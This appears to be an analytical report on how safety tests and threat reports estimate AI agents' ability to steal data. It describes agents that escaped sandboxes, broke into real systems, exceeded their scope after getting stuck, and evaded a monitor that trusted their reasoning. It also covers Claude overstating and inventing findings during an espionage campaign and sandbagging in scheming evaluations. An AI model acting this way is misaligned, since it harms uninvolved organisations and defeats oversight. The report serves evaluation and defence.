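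Tests can understate or overstate an agent's willingness to steal. The measured rate may be too low when an agent recognises an alignment test. In the hacking tests, the rate may have been too high because treating everything as simulated may have made the agents more willing to attack. The research model is the extreme example, since it never stopped when its reasoning contained one statement and always stopped when it contained the other. The bias may be much smaller for Mythos 5, because stronger evidence that the systems were real changed what it wrote more than what it did. If the effect differs this much between models, a developer can't correct for it with one standard adjustment.

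The missing safeguards also raise the rates measured in tests. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its three main incidents through the filters it uses on released models, which would have blocked all three almost at the start. A customer using the public product would have found it very hard to get Claude to do the same. This is only partly reassuring for the insurer, because those filters look for hacking, and an office agent can leak a customer's file in an ordinary email.

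Many of the agents went out of bounds after getting stuck, a cause of high rates that could easily occur in an office too. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into someone else's system. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to give up without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The insurer's agent will also receive requests it can't fulfil, such as an employee asking for a file that the agent has no permission to open. A test with only solvable tasks wouldn't show what it does next. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the target was real, and they gave no warning of misbehaviour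 this severe.

However, all these agents were told to attack something, and the insurer's agent will not be. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use for that reason. The sandbox results are some reason for caution, because those jobs were ordinary software work and three of the five models in the table still tried to escape in about half or more of their runs.

### Realism and containment

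Testers make a cyber range look real so that the results will apply to real networks. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence to a model that it has left the range. If an agent can't tell the range from a real company's network, it also can't tell when it has reached a real one by mistake, so testers have to rely on network controls, not the agent's judgement, to contain it.

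Internet access has a similar trade-off. UK AISI had allowed it so that agents could download tools, and admits it didn't reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It has since stopped granting access by default. OpenAI went further during its response and initially blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment. It also removed the package service there and accepted that its stricter controls would slow research.

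These restrictions could make a model look weaker than it is. A criminal's agent could download the tools it needed, but an agent under these restrictions has to write them or do without. In the simulated company networks, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 3 successes to 37 when it got better tools. Testers can install tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent would have looked for.

Reminding an agent of the permitted scope can keep it from going further, but not reliably. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Scope limits can also make a test underestimate what an agent is able to steal, because an agent that obeys them may not try a route that a thief would have used. Letting the agent give up can have the same effect, because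 it may abandon a theft that it might have completed with more persistence.

Live monitoring can end a run at the first forbidden step, so testers don't learn what the agent could have done next. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors for reviewing transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when that reasoning was removed.

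The restrictions seem justified despite their drawbacks, since without them agents would break into more companies that never agreed to take part in a test. A developer still has to account for them in a safety case. A model's failure to steal the data in a sealed network, with strict rules and a monitor ready to intervene, is weaker evidence of inability than the same failure with open access. Scores from before and after the summer of 2026 may not be comparable, and a new model could look safer than its predecessor only because its testers allowed it to do less.

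UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by building controls that allow some network traffic and block the rest. OpenAI's package service was a partial connection of this kind, and the agents got out through it.

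## Data theft with deployed models, compared with earlier assessments

The 2026 test incidents were accidents, but people had been deliberately using released models to steal data since at least the summer of 2025. Those thefts provide a check on what developers had concluded before releasing the models.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton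 of human work* reports 30 or more breached organisations, but that is the number of targets.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Across Anthropic's two examples, a break-in and a database theft, Claude worked for a total of 3 to 10 hours and the human operators for 7 to 30 minutes.

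Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Some of the login details it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were public information. The operators had to spend time checking every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and it appears to leave out the work of building the software that ran the campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. He also estimated that without AI, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to step in, or which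 tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

### What Anthropic had concluded about its models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, about two weeks after it detected the campaign. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* says the red teamers' comments suggested that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations".

The campaign doesn't directly refute that statement, because the attackers almost certainly used older models. Anthropic's report on the campaign doesn't say which version they used, but the company was already banning the group's accounts before Sonnet 4.5 came out. The most likely candidates are Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 did better than all three on most of the hacking tests in its system card, so if an older model could do most of the work in a real espionage campaign, Sonnet 4.5 probably could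 too. The card also concludes more broadly that "current AI models" could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events.

In a separate assessment in May 2025, Anthropic concluded that the older models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, did not show catastrophically risky hacking abilities. One danger it had considered was that a model would let elite attackers run many operations in parallel, possibly with tools built by experts, which is a fairly good description of the September campaign. Given 30 attempts at each of four small network challenges, Opus 4 solved two and Sonnet 4 solved one. Anthropic also tested Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4, with the Incalmo toolkit on three simulated company networks. Singer and colleagues later tested Sonnet 4 with Incalmo, and it succeeded in 37 of their 40 networks.

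Opus 4.1, the newest of the candidates, got the lightest assessment. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* relies entirely on automated tests, with no expert red-teaming and only some of the usual hacking evaluations. Anthropic considered the model a small improvement on Opus 4, and the company's safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 capture-the-flag challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16. Those scores support Anthropic's view that the improvement was small, but they are little evidence of what either model could do for a skilled group with its own software.

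### Harm without advanced attacks

Critics of the Sonnet 4.5 card can object that an attack doesn't have to be advanced to do harm. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained to his followers that the techniques in Anthropic's report were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. He was playing down the report's importance, but his point also supports the objection to the card, because if he is right, off-the-shelf techniques were enough to get into government agencies and major technology companies.

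An earlier case supports the same objection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and social security numbers. Claude helped decide which files to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

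That operation probably wouldn't count as mostly autonomous, because a person directed it much more closely than in the espionage campaign. It was still the kind of theft that the insurance company fears. Anthropic had published the case a month before the Sonnet 4.5 card, but the card's conclusions about hacking cite only test results and red teamers' opinions.

A model can also be dangerous even if it fails against most of its targets, as the espionage group did. If each attack has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a group that attacks 30 organisations has a 79% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰).

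In Anthropic's defence, the card's threshold was mainly for catastrophes, and a handful of breaches is not a catastrophe in that sense. People also directed the campaign, and Klein told CyberScoop that this was why Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic.

This defends the claim about catastrophes well, but the red teamers' opinion less well, because 80% to 90% of the tactical work is "mostly" in the ordinary sense. The role of human operators doesn't settle the matter either, because one of the three dangers Anthropic was monitoring in the card was help for sophisticated groups, including states. According to the card, a model might increase that danger while doing a smaller part of an attack. A finding that the model can't do most of an attack by itself therefore doesn't rule the danger out.

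### Weak elicitation or the wrong question

Better elicitation would probably have made the earlier assessments more accurate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by Anthropic staff, compares the espionage group with other attackers the company had caught. The group used 30 recognised hacking techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. It differed from them in its scaffold, which let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Anthropic, by contrast, had tested Sonnet 4.5 on simulated networks without the toolkit.

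Four days after the release, Anthropic acknowledged the value of repeated attempts in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). The post reports that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced known flaws in 28.9% of software projects with one attempt and a $2 limit, and in 66.7% with 30 attempts and no such limit, at a cost of about $45 per project. It points out that real attackers are seldom restricted to $2. It also cites the extortion case as a reason to think AI hacking had reached an inflection point. Its tone there is more worried than the card's, although both documents cover the same model.

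No one has published a test of the older models with the espionage group's software, so how much they were under-elicited is unknown. But the larger mistake was probably that most of Anthropic's tests measured what the model could do alone, while the attackers were people using a model. One invented password can ruin an unattended test run, but an operator in the campaign could spot it and send Claude back to work. Such errors can therefore greatly lower a model's test score without making it much less useful to a thief. Even perfect elicitation of the model working alone would not have measured how useful it was to one.

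Testers can investigate this with an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. Anthropic ran no such trials for Opus 4.1. The insurance company would also want to know what one competent criminal could do with a rented model, and it can't learn that from the phrase "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous operations".

### Thefts reported in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was warning against equating autonomy with harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The table lists the main cases of data theft.

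| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they took or reached |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 | Mail from at least 8 organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | No total given | More than a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company |
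| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | Student records, citizen records and access to a retailer's systems |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies, plus earlier targets | About 26 gigabytes from one victim |
| French-speaking political activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 organisations; an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

The activist worked alone, and two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates. In the theft that reached about 200 organisations, AI agents did nearly all the work. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still usually chose the victims, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

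These cases are hard to compare with assessments made before release because Anthropic doesn't say which versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus the attackers used. Readers therefore can't look up what the company had concluded about those models. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, so, as in 2025, a finding that a model couldn't carry out advanced operations would not have ruled them out.

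OpenAI has published less on this kind of theft, though thieves have reportedly used its agents too. The case studies in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, mostly concern scams and influence campaigns. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes logs recovered from a campaign that used both OpenAI's Codex and Claude, but VPNCentral is a trade site and its account is much less detailed than Anthropic's reports.

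### Why threat reports can't supply a rate

A threat report can include a theft only if someone attempted it, it succeeded and the developer noticed. The expected number of reported thefts is

D = N · p · d

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that the developer detects a successful theft. Five reported thefts could come from 50 attempts with a 10% success rate and perfect detection. They could equally come from 5,000 attempts with the same success rate if the developer detects only 1% of thefts, or from 5,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate and perfect detection. Developers don't publish N, and they can't measure d from the cases they caught.

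The figures for individual attackers don't solve this problem. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, but those are the organisations that one successful attacker was tracking. The Russian-speaking group's 20 or more targets include some that may have appeared only in its plans. An average of such figures would have no clear meaning. Anthropic also says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

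A larger sample has the same weakness if it contains only attackers the developer caught. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail about what the attackers had done. The share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this. Exfiltration made up 2.8% of the actions they recorded, but that isn't the share of attackers who stole data, since one attacker could account for many actions of other kinds.

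Developers are also more likely to detect some operations than others. The 2025 espionage campaign was detected because of its sustained activity, so threat reports may over-represent large campaigns. Some attackers in the 2026 cases used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which makes their activity look like the customers' own. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers sometimes use different AI models at different points in an operation, so one developer may see only part of it. A thief who runs an open-weight model on private computers may not appear in any developer's records.

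For the same reason, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it reported in September 2026. The models' safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have had too little access or escaped notice. UK AISI was testing an early Mythos model in April, so attackers could have misused this class of model for at most part of the eight months.

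One confirmed theft in which a model did an essential part of the work is enough to refute a claim that the model can't help people steal data. It can be more convincing than a success on a cyber range, because the victim was real and the attacker had to get past the developer's safeguards, which testers often switch off. Those safeguards also make a failure in deployment harder to interpret, because a model stopped by a filter might otherwise have completed the theft.

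## Outside reviews of developers' safety arguments and what the rules require

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's evidence supports its safety conclusion, and may find a weak argument before a theft involving a deployed model exposes it. A detailed public example of such a review, from April 2026, concerns a danger other than data theft, but the developer had made the same kind of argument, that a model that failed at a task in testing would be unable to do it in deployment.

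### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It presented tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at both, although lacking either ability would have been enough for the argument.

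*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the safety case's main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

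For each claim C, the reviewers asked whether the evidence E would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, that is, whether P(E | C) is greater than P(E | not C). If the two probabilities are equal, the evidence does not help assess the claim, however much of it there is. Kaur uses the same comparison, with numbers, to calculate how strong a failed red-team campaign is as evidence. The reviewers published only verbal grades because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the test results too dependent on one another.

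| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

So the evidence gave moderate support to the narrow claim, about these tasks, and only weak support to the claim that matters for deployment.

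Part of the reason is that there were fewer distinct tests than it seemed. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three different tests. Of the five stealth tests, they gave real weight to two, in which the model had to cover its tracks or get past an active monitor. A model could fail some of the others because it planned or used its tools badly, and such a failure is weak evidence about stealth.

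The other reason is that Google DeepMind had mostly tested the model in isolation, in single sessions. A deployed agent may have tools, a memory of earlier sessions, and instructions that contain facts it would otherwise have to discover. The reviewers listed eleven components of such a system, and the tests covered one of them, the language model.

Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence and graded it. They found that this made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that the grades were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise to other reviewers only if there is time. That seems right, since a grade of "weak" adds little to the reasons behind it. Separating the narrow claim from the broad one is useful even without the grades.

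The published review includes no reply from Google DeepMind, but the company had raised several of the objections itself in its safety case. It acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that the human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that sandbagging or poor elicitation might explain the low results. The reviewers complain that the company listed these doubts without estimating their size or explaining why they were acceptable.

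The reviewers also held the case to a very high standard. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They noted that systems able to cause severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion runs without a failure. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or more than about 100 deaths. A theft of the insurance company's customer records would normally fall far short of that, so the insurer can reasonably accept weaker evidence, though the narrowness of the tests is a problem under any standard.

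Outside reviews can take too long to keep up with new models. Google DeepMind had expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but the review came out eleven months after the case. Anthropic's Mythos Preview went through two versions with different hacking results within about a month. A three-month review would have to start well before release to keep up with changes that fast.

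### The same distinction in a test of data theft

The insurer's red team can likewise separate the narrow claim that the agent, with these tools and this budget, can't get the records out of the copy of the office from the broad claim that the deployed agent can't get them out of the real one.

If an agent can steal from the copy and does so in 1% of runs, the red team would still see 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. If the agent can't steal, the red team would always see 300 clean runs. That result is therefore about 20 times as likely if the narrow claim is true, which is strong support for the claim.

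The broad claim is false if the agent can steal data from the real office. In that case, there may be, say, a 50% chance that the test would miss the theft however long it ran, because the copy lacks the route or the red team lacks the right tools. Otherwise, the test would again show a theft in 1% of runs. The chance of 300 clean runs is then about 52% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), so this result is only about 1.9 times as likely if the agent cannot steal as it is if the agent can.

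Extra runs barely help, since even three million clean runs would raise the ratio only to 2, the highest it could go. If the developer instead improved the copy and the elicitation until the chance of a complete miss fell to 10%, the original 300 runs would give a ratio of about 7. These percentages are invented, and in practice nobody knows the chance of a complete miss. But that chance limits how strong the evidence from clean runs can be, and a developer that reports only the number of runs leaves it out.

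Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also questioned whether a model needs the tested abilities to do harm. Their counterexamples include the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems. The update passed the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything. Similarly, a finding that an office agent can't break into a network doesn't rule out accidental leaks, such as the agent putting a former employee's password in a welcome email.

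In one of their scenarios, an agent steals data. A researcher tests the agent in an environment with too much access and an open internet connection, and it sends internal credentials to an outside location. The reviewers considered this moderately plausible, and thought stealth would help the agent but was not necessary. Several of the incidents disclosed that summer began with the same mistake, a test environment that was more open than the testers realised.

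### What developers promise about elicitation

Reviewers can judge elicitation only if developers say what they did, or at least what they intend to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, or published policies for managing severe risks, from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. For a high score, a company might commit to testing a fine-tuned or helpful-only model and state how much compute it will use for the training.

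The table gives the scores for this criterion and two related ones.

| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Schedule for retesting | Outsiders repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
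| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median score for elicitation is 37.5%, about twice the median overall score of 18%, so elicitation is one of the better-covered subjects. But five companies say nothing about it. Naver promises to retest every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold, but doesn't justify how much effort it will put into elicitation. Frequent tests with weak elicitation could miss the same ability every quarter. OpenAI gives the best account of its methods but doesn't commit to a regular schedule.

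Outsiders would have trouble correcting either fault. Not one company promises to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

The scores rate what companies promise in their published policies. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more than it publishes, or fail to do what it has published, and that their criteria don't measure how good a process is. Anthropic's 75% is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on simulated networks without the Incalmo toolkit. The policy's promises about elicitation may not have applied to those tests, because the policy set no formal threshold for hacking.

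### What researchers report

Developers and their critics also cite academic papers as evidence of what models can't do. *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026, audits 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. Its two researchers used an AI model to extract details from every abstract and from the full text of 4,766 papers, and checked samples of its work against that of human coders.

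Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Of 524 full-text papers that tested such a model, only 111 (21.2%) stated whether the mode was on. Among abstracts, the share was 2.2%. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The reviewers found the same jump from a narrow claim to a broad one in Google DeepMind's case.

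*Frontier Lag* also cites a smaller audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. If hacking research is similar, readers will usually learn which model failed but seldom what tools it had.

The audit is a reason to check the methods section before relying on a paper that reports a failure. But it doesn't show that better elicitation would have changed any paper's result, and it didn't examine developers' safety cases.

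### The EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets a standard for elicitation. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the relevant appendix in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match the capabilities of potential misusers and the setting in which people are expected to use the model. These methods include adjusting the compute, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning the model.

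Tests that match what misusers could do can differ greatly from tests that match the expected setting, because a criminal who rents the model can add tools and compute that the insurer's email agent will never have. A developer that ran only one kind of test would not have covered both criminal use of the model and the hijacking of a deployed assistant.

Requiring "state of the art" testing methods gives only limited protection. With the best existing set-up that Singer and colleagues could find in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of 40 simulated networks, compared with 37 using their new toolkit. A developer using the earlier set-up could have reasonably argued that its methods were state of the art. The requirement to match what misusers can do is stricter in principle, since a criminal might build such a toolkit first, but a developer can't easily prove that it has anticipated tools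 nobody has published.

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. A developer can therefore decline the Code's elicitation standard without breaking the law, provided it meets its obligations under the Act another way.

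Those obligations have been binding since 2 August 2025, when the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026.

Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promises nothing specific about elicitation has few commitments it could break, so a law like this may make companies more cautious about making promises as well as more honest about them.

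### What a safety case should disclose

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list what reviewers need from a developer that relies on tests, including the model version, prompts, scaffolding, tools and monitors, the criteria for success, any measures against sandbagging, and the reasons to think the results carry over to deployment. For a test of data theft, readers also need to know which safeguards were on, how many attempts there were, how many tokens each attempt could use, and why the red team stopped.

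The insurer's developer could give most of this in a few sentences:

> The red team tested the version released on 3 March, with its safety training in place and its filters off. The agent had the insurer's email and database tools and a command line. It made 300 attempts of up to 10 million tokens each, and 240 were cut off at that limit. The team stopped because its two weeks were over.

These details show that the result doesn't cover an update released in April. The model's safety training was still in place, so refusals may have hidden some of its ability. Most attempts ran out of tokens, which makes them weak evidence about an attacker with a larger token budget. The team also stopped because time ran out, not because further effort had stopped helping. A summary such as "300 attempts without a theft" would be just as accurate but would omit all of these limits.

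The rule for when to stop testing also affects what a clean result shows. If the agent's true theft rate is 1% and the red team runs batches of 300 attempts until one is clean, each batch has about a 5% chance of being clean, and the team has an even chance of getting a clean one within 14 batches. The reader therefore needs to know about the other batches. The reader also needs to know the earlier results if the red team found three thefts, the developer closed each hole, and the final 300 attempts were clean. Those attempts are a fair test of the repaired system, but the three earlier holes are a reason to suspect another in the same office.

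Developers have good reason to withhold the details of a successful attack, since disclosing them could help attackers, and the reviewers accept that some material has to stay private. They ask developers to state that this material exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. Security is a poor reason to leave out token budgets, numbers of attempts and stopping rules, because these would help an attacker very little.

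The insurer may still get none of these details. In an August follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four others consider a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. Such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own, but they write that frontier developers don't currently make such safety cases available. The insurer would have to test the agent itself or ask the developer for the details before signing the contract.
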